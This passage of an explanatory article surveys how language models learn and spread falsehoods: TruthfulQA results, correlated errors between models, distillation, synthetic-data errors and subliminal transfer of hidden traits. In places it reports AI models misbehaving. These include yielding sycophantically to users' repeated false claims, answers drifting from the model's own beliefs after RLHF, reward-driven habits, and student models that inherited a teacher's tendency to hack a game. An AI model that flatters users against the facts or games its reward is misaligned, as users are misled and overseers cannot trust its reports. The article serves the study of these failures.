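*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) supports the second premise. When the training text contains several answers to one question, pretraining raises the probability of all of them. But the number of texts that state a fact doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) compared how often facts occur in pretraining text with whether models could answer questions about them at different points in training. The models forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer. When a fact appears in training may also matter, as may the names the text uses for the people or things involved.

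The wording of a question also affects the answer, because a model predicts the next words from the words before them. The chance of a false answer depends on how common that answer is in texts that resemble the prompt. People who write "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" are often about to explain that it doesn't. So the myth could be more common than the correction on the web as a whole and still be the less likely continuation of that question.

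### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat popular mistakes. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that the training text makes likely.

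The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The human figure, 94%, comes from one participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

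| Model | Instructions | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | Default | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | Default | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, largest | Encourage truthful answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3, largest | Encourage false answers | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-Neo/J, smallest | Default | 43.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J, largest | Default | 26.8% | 18.2% |
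| Human participant | None | 94% | 87% |

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it avoided stating anything false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. Small models often gave answers that were true but useless. The last column counts only true answers that were also informative, and by that measure the largest models did slightly better than the smallest.

In a multiple-choice version, where a model couldn't avoid a false answer by being vague, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was still 12% less truthful than the smallest, and no model clearly beat random guessing.

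Instructions that encouraged the largest GPT-3 model to be truthful nearly tripled its share of true answers. But its share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points, because most of the additional true answers were uninformative.

Lin and colleagues had also deliberately made the test harder for GPT-3. They tried their first batch of questions on its largest version and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The filtering could have favored questions that confused GPT-3 for reasons unrelated to popular myths, such as odd phrasing.

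"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" gives fairly good evidence that the way its questions were selected doesn't explain why larger models scored worse on them. GPT-Neo/J also got worse with size, although it wasn't used to select questions. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions made by changing one to three words in each original question. Rewording the original questions while keeping their meaning made little difference to the scores.

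TruthfulQA doesn't establish that the false answers were in the majority. Lin and colleagues inferred from the models' behavior that these answers were common, but didn't count texts. Some myths may be more widely known than believed, and an article that debunks a myth has to mention it.

### How later training changed the scores

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on sample answers and people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Some of the first gains on TruthfulQA came from human feedback and web access. *WebGPT* (2021) describes versions of GPT-3 that could browse the web and had learned from human feedback. All of them beat every ordinary GPT-3 model on the benchmark, and the larger ones gave more answers that were both true and informative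 than the smaller ones did.

In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team revisited the benchmark in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance. Larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones, even when they had only been pretrained. Models with further training still did much better than purely pretrained models of similar general ability, which suggests that the further training contributed a good deal to their scores.

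Other results are less encouraging. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA before and after RLHF and reports an average drop of 25%, most of it from the stage in which models imitate sample answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores for several models that had been through later training, including 51.1% for Mixtral 8×22B and 67.0% for Qwen2-72B. These scores are far below human performance, and may not be comparable with Claude's because the benchmark exists in several formats.

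A model can also do well on the multiple-choice version without knowing the facts. The TruthfulQA team's 2025 update introduced a format with one true and one false answer per question, to stop models from guessing by comparing the options. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of these answers, such as their length, how much they hedge and how many negations they contain. It identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

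This is partly due to the subject, since the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". But a model that had learned to say no to anything strange would also score well. Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs that most clearly gave away the correct answer, leaving 476 of 790. Fourteen models ranked in nearly the same order on the shorter list as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915), so the older comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

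The benchmark is still useful for comparing two versions of one model, preferably by having them answer in their own words. A bad score is still informative, but a good score means less, because the questions have been public since 2021 and cover famous misconceptions, which many web pages correct. A good score can't show how a model handles a falsehood that most sources repeat and nobody has written a correction for.

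### Whether truth has an advantage over consistency

A model that picks up patterns across many documents might favor the truth even when most texts on a subject are wrong, because the truth is consistent with other records. The real opening date of a bridge, for example, agrees with photographs, railway timetables and the engineer's letters. Mistaken dates often conflict with these records and with each other.

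*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tested a version of this idea on small models trained from scratch. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The preprint compares the probability a model gives the correct solution with the total probability it gives all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written. A model that only copied the proportions of its training text would give the correct solution exactly half of the combined probability, however many forms the errors took.

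The result depended on the kind of error:

- **Scattered errors.** When each problem had its own random mistake, the correct solution got 59.0% in the largest of the four main models, which had 86 million weights, or parameters. The three smaller models showed no preference for it.
- **One consistent false rule.** When the same wrong rule produced all the mistakes of a given type, the correct solution got 48.8%. The shortfall below 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.
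- **Errors in a learnable pattern.** In a further test with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the mistake varied from problem to problem, but a digit in the problem determined which one appeared. The share of the correct solution fell to between 43% and 45%.

The models also tended to follow the majority when its errors were consistent. When 60% of the text followed the false rule, they preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had less effect. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, the models gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict, though wrong solutions still received most of it.

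The preprint's test with Wikipedia paragraphs had much the same result. Names throughout half of the text were replaced according to one fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph slightly less than half the time.

A single author did this work, using models far smaller than commercial ones. The current version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first, including that the preference for truth appears at every model size. It also reports an unexplained exception, in which a consistent false rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem and the correct solution got about 56%.

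The mathematical texts also make the truth hard to identify, because nothing else in them conflicts with a false rule. By contrast, a wrong opening date for a bridge might contradict an 1875 newspaper report of a train crossing it. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much consistency helps models learn the truth about well-documented subjects. It's probably a better guide to isolated claims, such as the name of a microscope or the number of people with a rare disease. Mistakes that models copy from one another also resemble the consistent false rule more than the scattered errors.

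### Learning which sources to trust

Texts also differ in quality, and a model could learn to trust some sources more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found some evidence that models do this without anyone labelling the sources.

They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases. The training text for a model with 2.8 billion parameters then contained two kinds of short document. One kind linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. The other was a question with its answer, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The experiment had two stages:

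1. Documents with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers. Documents with another tag never did.
2. The model trained on new aliases under both tags, this time with no questions or answers to check them against.

Afterwards the model answered questions about the new people better if the reliable tag had introduced them. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It was greater in larger models and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though nothing in the training procedure explicitly required that.

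In this experiment, though, the model could learn that a source was "reliable" only in the sense that it agreed with the rest of the training data. If nearly all of that data shared a mistake, a model might learn to discount an accurate source because it disagreed. Source reputation therefore helps most when a falsehood comes from a source that is often wrong about other things too, such as a forum full of hoaxes. It helps much less with a bad scan of a respectable journal, or with a fake paper that a medical journal has cited.

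The experiment also has limits and unexplained results. When the researchers asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one, and they aren't sure why. The effect disappeared for some word orders. The model learned a little from the unreliable source even in the first stage, probably because the alias and the wrong name were next to each other. Ordinary web pages don't have a consistent tag, so a model would have to recognize a source from its style or from a name in the text.

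### Checks that developers add

Later training can favor a true answer that a minority of sources gave, but only if whoever supplies the feedback recognizes it as true. Someone who believes the myth that knuckle-cracking is harmful may reward an answer that repeats it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* argues that preference data often favor helpful, fluent answers over careful fact-checking, which trains models to agree with users' misconceptions. It offers this explanation for the mediocre TruthfulQA scores without testing it.

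*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives more direct evidence that feedback can do harm. It measured how closely a model's claims matched what the model had been told about the facts, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The score fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards. This was mainly because the model's answers followed its estimates of what was true less closely, as the estimates themselves had not become much worse.

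The results look better when the feedback is about accuracy. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning that rewards truthfulness on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the training methods in the study, it produced the most correct answers and the fewest hallucinations. It helped most clearly on hard questions that almost no method could answer, where the other models tended to invent answers and the TruthRL models rarely did.

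Training a model to hold back when it has little evidence would probably help less with a mistake that most sources repeat, because the repetition makes it look well supported. This training also needs questions with known answers, and the answer key can contain the same mistake.

Later training doesn't necessarily teach a model many new facts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Later training can make a model more likely to give a right answer it has already learned, but if every text it learned from was wrong, someone has to put the right answer into the later training data.

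Reasoning step by step may help when a falsehood conflicts with something else the model has learned. A model that recalls that a bridge opened in 1877 and that a train crossed it in 1875 may notice the conflict. It can't catch an error this way in an isolated number, such as the share of people with a rare disease. It may also start from the popular mistake and reason correctly from there.

Tools differ in how much they depend on text. A calculator gives the same result however many web pages have the sum wrong. An AI system that can run programs can therefore check claims that can be computed, even when most of its sources are wrong. A search engine only supplies more text, which helps if the results include a correction or an official record, such as a list of ministers.

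### Why counting sources misleads

A natural way to deal with unreliable sources is to consult several and go with the majority. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five sources is right with probability 0.6. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If five sources are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If all five copied one source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single source.

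The benefit also disappears if three of the five sources share an origin. Those three always form the majority, so the two independent sources never affect the outcome and the chance that the majority is right is again 60%. If only two share an origin, the chance is about 65%.

The error is larger when all five sources agree. If both answers seemed equally likely at first, agreement between five independent sources raises the probability of their answer to 88%, while agreement between five copies raises it only to 60%, the same as a single source would. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be far too confident.

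Independence isn't enough if the sources are usually wrong. With five independent sources that are each right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more such sources lowers that figure. Independent sources can be usually wrong when people arrive at the same misconception separately, for instance because it seems obvious.

Pretraining does something close to counting sources. Developers remove many duplicates first, but a chatbot usually rewrites a claim when it passes it on, so software that looks for matching text may not recognize the new version as a copy.

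### Different models, same mistakes

The same arithmetic applies when someone asks several chatbots and trusts the majority answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often different models choose the same wrong answer.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
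| Pairs choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

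These figures don't show that one model learned its mistakes from another. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so agreeing more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence of copying. Most models have also trained on much of the same web text. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern among the best models, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. Still, for a user who wants a second opinion, how often models make the same mistakes matters more than why.

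*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right three-quarters of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

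The overlap also weakens checks in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key. When the grader and the other model made the same mistake, the mistake counted as correct. Each grader therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, often especially those from its own company. A developer who uses one model to screen training text written by another can expect some shared errors to get through in the same way.

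### Repeating a false claim to a chatbot

One user who repeats a claim fifty times is still one source. In a 2026 study in Scientific Reports, University of Arizona researchers tested whether chatbots treat such a user as one source. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the seven models affirmed the false statements in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses.

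Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest figure, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the seven models, had the highest. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 1%, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. It also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement in 34 of the 100 conversations, according to Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*.

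The University of Arizona's *Study*, a press release about the research, says that all seven models did worse on obscure topics, and takes this as a sign that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. Inc. Russia gives the numbers behind this. A group of less clear-cut statements made up 18% of the total but 23.4% of the cases in which a model agreed, so models accepted them about 1.4 times as often as the rest. One of these statements, that coffee stunts growth, is a well-known myth, so a lack of training text may not be the whole explanation. For some of them, the problem could be that too much of the text repeats them.

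Arguing worked less well than plain repetition on most of the models. The researchers used 33 prompts that escalated from mild disagreement to insults, and GPT-3.5's rate of agreement fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. Perhaps arguing makes the dispute more obvious. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. Its rate of agreement rose from 1% to 22.2%, but it often answered sarcastically, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether it really agreed.

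All seven models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The repeated statements were part of the conversation and didn't change the models' weights, so the study also didn't measure the effect of training on a falsehood that most sources repeat. When the researchers showed the models their own mistakes and asked them to reconsider, four of the seven corrected every one, so they could evidently still produce the right answer. GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the fifty repetitions have no further effect unless someone publishes the exchange or the developer trains on it.

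## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Developers train models on chatbots' answers, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the answers were on web pages they had collected. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened, but a sign of it appeared in December 2023, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok refused a request on the grounds that "it goes against OpenAI’s use case policy".

### Chatbots that name the wrong company

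Grok's developer, xAI, competes with OpenAI and has no reason to apply OpenAI's policies. The security tester Jax Winterbourne posted the refusal within days of Grok's wide release, according to *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023). The Hindu reported that some users wondered whether xAI had used OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, denied it. In a post reprinted by The Daily Dot, he wrote that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally collected some in its web data. He called the problem very rare and promised later versions wouldn't have it.

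Simon Willison, the developer who had chronicled Bing's troubles, doubted that this was an accident and suspected that xAI had tuned Grok on ChatGPT's answers. Musk later confirmed in testimony that xAI had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok, so deliberate distillation did happen at some point. That doesn't show where Grok's 2023 refusal came from, since Grok could have picked up the same sentence by accident or through distillation.

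A year later, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. DeepSeek gave an explanation much like xAI's, saying that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that it had not set out to include them. OpenAI said that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, but it didn't publish the evidence. Here too, the public evidence that one model's text reached another is much stronger than the evidence for either company's account of how it happened.

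*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. Such slips are a poor test for distillation, though, because a heavily distilled model can show few of them. Microsoft explicitly designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT models, yet Phi-4 did not get the highest score for identity slips in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which suggests that its developers had cleaned up the text about who the model was.

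A model can also get its name wrong without having a teacher. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's chatbot Wenxin when someone asked in Chinese, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. GPT-4's training data perhaps included a good deal about GPT-3 and little about GPT-4. Gemini-Pro may have given the chatbot name most common on Chinese web pages.

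### How a teacher's answer becomes a student's mistake

A student model can learn a false statement from a teacher that made no mistake. When ChatGPT writes "OpenAI made me," the sentence is true, so a fact-checker going through the training data would have no reason to delete it. It becomes false when another model, such as Grok, repeats it.

Most errors that a student inherits were already errors in the teacher's output. If the teacher wrongly answers that a bridge opened in 1877, training on that answer pushes the student towards 1877, even if the student had learned the right year in pretraining.

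On the web, if one article gives the wrong year, others may give the right one. A set of distilled answers may not include the right year at all, because one teacher wrote them all and tends to make the same mistake however the question is worded. Asking the teacher each question ten times and keeping the most common answer removes its occasional mistakes, but makes the mistakes it makes most of the time more frequent. Always picking the most probable token also makes those mistakes more frequent.

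### Error rates in synthetic and real text

Yang's dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), measured how often synthetic documents contain factual errors. To produce extra training text without a stronger teacher, Yang's team found pairs of similar documents in a web collection and trained a model to write the second document of a pair after reading the first. The model then wrote new documents based on the whole collection. The team used automated fact-checking tools to look for verifiable errors in samples of 10,000 documents.

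| Documents | Model that wrote them | Share with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 billion weights, 10 billion tokens of real text | 15.1% |
| Synthetic | 3 billion weights, 50 billion tokens of real text | 8.7% |
| Synthetic | 6 billion weights, 50 billion tokens of real text | 6.5% |
| Real web pages | None | 1.8% |

Documents from even the best of the three models contained errors 3.6 times as often as the web pages it had learned from. These rates are the share of documents with at least one error, so they don't measure how often individual sentences are wrong. The true rates are probably higher for all four groups, since a tool can't verify everything. The reported 1.8% for ordinary web pages looks low.

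One of Yang's examples shows an error that such a tool could easily miss. In the original forum post about San Diego coffee houses, the reviewer complains that Café Lestat has good beans but average baristas who can't make excellent espresso. In one synthetic version, the café is "a standout" with amazing baristas, and almost half of the city's coffee shops are on a single avenue. The model kept the subject but reversed the judgment, and a later model that learned from this text would have no sign that the reviewer disagreed.

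Still, models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text did better on general-knowledge and reasoning tests than models trained on the real text repeated 20 times. In the smallest experiment, synthetic text made up 37.5% of the training tokens. If the documents were of similar length, about 6.8% of the training text would have contained an error, up from 1.8%. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests nevertheless rose from 47.7% to 50.0%.

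So some extra errors can be worth accepting if the alternative is running out of text. But a model's average score over thousands of questions can rise even as it learns a few hundred new falsehoods. Yang didn't trace individual errors from the synthetic documents to the answers of the models trained on them.

### Keeping the teacher close to a source

One way to reduce invented claims is to give the teacher a source and ask it to write only about that. Yang tested this with EntiGraph, a method in which GPT-4 reads an article or short book, lists the people, places and ideas in it, and describes how two or three of them are related. Members of the team checked 150 sentences of the output. About half were matters of interpretation, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest.

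That rate is good for a single sentence, but if each factual sentence has a 5.6% chance of lacking support, a document with ten of them has a 44% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. An unsupported sentence isn't necessarily false. The 5.6% estimate is based on only about 70 factual sentences, labelled by people involved in the work.

*It's All Training* (2026) trains models only on synthetic text tied to sources. Its collection, SYNTH, contains nearly 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For each passage, one model writes questions and another answers them with the passage in view. About a fifth of the questions are absurd, ambiguous or built on a false premise, and the right response is to refuse, correct the user or hedge. Without these questions, every question in the training text would have a confident answer, and the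 student would learn to answer everything.

The researchers then asked the finished models about 500 subjects from those articles. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the answers into separate claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, it supported 79.3% for a SYNTH model with about 600 million weights and 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as much text.

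The advantage depended on the subject. The largest SYNTH model scored 82% on articles it had trained on, about the same as comparable web-trained models, and 62% on 600 Wikipedia articles outside the collection. It declined to answer questions on roughly 67% of those unfamiliar subjects. OLMoE, a web-trained model, declined only 7% and got 81% right, presumably because it had read about many of the subjects elsewhere.

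These results suggest that grounding is useful, but they don't isolate its effect. The models being compared differ in their data, design and later training, and the paper doesn't report the same test for a model trained on answers written without the passages. Somebody also has to check the passages themselves, because a teacher that stays faithful to its source can repeat the source's errors. The pipeline reuses each passage about a hundred times, so if the Wikipedia article on the bridge says 1877, the student may see the wrong year in a hundred differently worded examples.

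### A shortcut that spread without growing much

Student models can inherit bad reasoning habits as well as wrong facts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, studied one such habit in Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can take a shortcut and answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This usually works, but it fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

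Zhang and Pavlick trained one copy of the model to do the task and another to write new examples of it. They expected the synthetic examples to favor the shortcut and make the first copy rely on it more, so they also tested that copy on pairs where the shortcut fails.

The researchers' expectation mostly didn't hold. Ordinary synthetic data lowered the score on the trick questions in only some set-ups, though extra human-written data usually helped more or did less harm. When the researchers kept only the synthetic examples that fitted the shortcut, accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails fell towards zero.

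Judging by the paper's counts, the ordinary data probably did so little damage because the shortcut worked only slightly more often on the synthetic examples than on the human-written ones. Pairs with complete word overlap were about twice as common in the synthetic examples, but they were more common both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Always answering "yes" to such pairs would have been right 89.9% of the time on the human-written examples and 91.7% on the synthetic ones.

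Zhang and Pavlick's results suggest that synthetic text may pass on an error without magnifying it. The results cover one shortcut in one model over one round of training, and they don't cover factual mistakes. The same generator wrote both the deliberately biased examples and the other set, which shows how easily selection can change the outcome.

### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had developed a growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before.

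The source was a personality called "Nerdy" that users could select. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had trained this personality by reinforcement learning, with a reward meant to encourage nerdiness. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI examined, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for other answers to the same problem.

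Goblins then became more frequent in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, at almost the same relative rate. OpenAI suggests that the models' own writing contributed to this increase. In its account, some rewarded answers mentioned the creatures, developers reused model-written answers as examples for further training, and the next model used the words more readily. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

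This is better evidence than the screenshots in Roose's case because OpenAI could inspect both the training process and the data, and it has rates from before and after. The cause of the growth is less certain. The reward probably caused most of it at first, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison of the same model trained with and without the creature-filled examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins. The instruction doesn't remove the habit from the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off and bring the mentions back.

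### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

A goblin is at least visible. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from text that never mentions it. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took a language model and instructed it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and filtered the results to remove anything that referred to owls.
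3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining number lists. This was the student.
4. They asked the student for its favorite animal.

Before training, the model answered "owl" about 12% of the time. Afterwards it did so about 60% of the time.

Students trained on number lists from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no comparable rise in their preference for owls, so practice with numbers was not the cause. The lists also didn't seem to contain a code that a model could simply read, because putting them in a model's prompt, without training, did not produce the preference. A teacher built on one of OpenAI's models could pass its preference to a student built on the same model, but generally not to one built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

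A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is a. The developer makes a teacher that prefers owls by raising a to 1, which also changes the teacher's answer about numbers from 0 to 1.

The student starts with a = b = 0 and trains only to match the teacher's answer about numbers. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises them together until each is 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5 as well, although nothing in its training was about owls.

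If the student comes from a different base model, the same weights may affect its behavior differently. For example, its liking for owls might be a − b. Training on the numbers again brings both weights to 0.5, so the liking for owls stays at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then takes a small training step, a small enough step of imitation won't move the student away from the teacher's new behavior, whatever text the student imitates. The proof covers only tiny steps, so it can't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of ordinary ones. It also doesn't quite apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher there had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

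### Later experiments on hidden traits

Steering vectors may explain how a teacher instructed to love cats passes that preference to its student. While a model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed list to these (a steering vector) can push all its answers in one direction. The instruction acts much like a steering vector. It slightly affects everything the teacher writes, including number sequences, and a student that learns to reproduce those sequences can end up with the same push built into its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies this idea using the original set-up on two freely available models, with 10,000 filtered examples per student.

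The strength of the effect varies widely. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated something. When the teacher loved the color crimson, students named it as their favorite 65% of the time. When the teacher loved owls, students named owls 9% of the time, compared with 60% in the original experiment. When the teacher hated crimson, students named it 3% of the time, and when the teacher hated owls, students never named them.

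Students of teachers that hated something still gave it a higher probability than the original model did, though they rarely chose it. In students that could also process images, internal representations of unrelated images moved closer to owls, with little difference between teachers that loved owls and teachers that hated them. Students picked up the subject more reliably than the teacher's opinion of it, a little like the claims about bixonimania that outlasted their disclaimers.

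A student may also learn a preference that is similar to its teacher's but not identical. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on the output of teachers that each preferred one of 30 colors, and found that the students often gave higher probabilities to related colors too. A developer who checks a student only for a preference for crimson might miss a new preference for another shade of red.

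More complicated behavior can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated text from a model that counted letters better. The best steering vector reached only 48.8%, so a shift in a single direction doesn't explain the whole gain. In another test, students that had seen only numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of their attempts. Every student in the paper showed its teacher's behavior less strongly than the teacher did, which looks more like imperfect copying than amplification.

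*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is still most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. But it cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a wide variety of questions. Ordinary answers leave more room than number lists for a teacher's preferences to affect what it writes, even when it doesn't name them.

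How closely a teacher is related to its student also affects how useful its text is for training. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on plain text from four sources. Its own text helped most, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with different training, helped less, and text from a Llama model often did harm. These experiments tested ability, not hidden preferences, but they suggest that choosing an unrelated teacher, which would make it harder for hidden traits to pass, might also give up much of the benefit of training.

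In these experiments, students picked up preferences, skills and habits from their teachers. The experiments don't show that a list of numbers can pass on a particular false fact, such as the bridge opening in 1877. Each student also trained heavily on one teacher's output, whereas a commercial model learns from many sources whose traits may partly cancel out.

### What a filter can find

To use a word filter, a developer has to know which words to look for. OpenAI could search its data for goblins after employees complained about them, but it still had to check how each word was used, because most mentions of frogs, for example, were legitimate. Similarly, a filter for mistaken identity has to distinguish passages in which a chatbot describes itself from news about OpenAI.

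Catching a wrong date requires a different filter, one that compares claims with a reliable source. Such a filter can work well for subjects that Wikipedia covers but badly for less documented ones, such as a café in San Diego. If the filter is a language model, it also has the weakness that Kim and colleagues found in models grading each other.

Filtering out bad examples would not stop a student model from picking up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers, because the lists contain no forbidden words or false statements. Filtering out unusual text may not help much either. Alemohammad and colleagues compared two collections of text that their student found almost equally predictable on average, and only one of them improved its reasoning.

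Testing the finished student is more promising, because a preference for owls is easy to find by asking about animals, but it is hard to know what to ask. A developer can put a broad set of questions to the student and to an otherwise identical model trained on a different teacher's text, then investigate wherever their answers differ. This requires a second training run and would miss any trait that both teachers share.

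Filtering can even add a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a variant in which the biased teacher scores existing examples instead of writing new ones, and the student trains on those that agree best with the teacher. A developer who uses a model to pick the cleanest documents is doing something similar, and would need to know that model's preferences as well as those of the models that wrote the text.

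## Training generation after generation on model output

A student model can become the next model's teacher. If each model passes on its errors and adds a few of its own, the errors may build up. Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse, in which models lose rare content first and accuracy later. A falsehood can also spread without collapse. For example, a wrong date can become more common while the text stays fluent and varied.

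### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, published in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They started with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and repeated the process up to the ninth generation.

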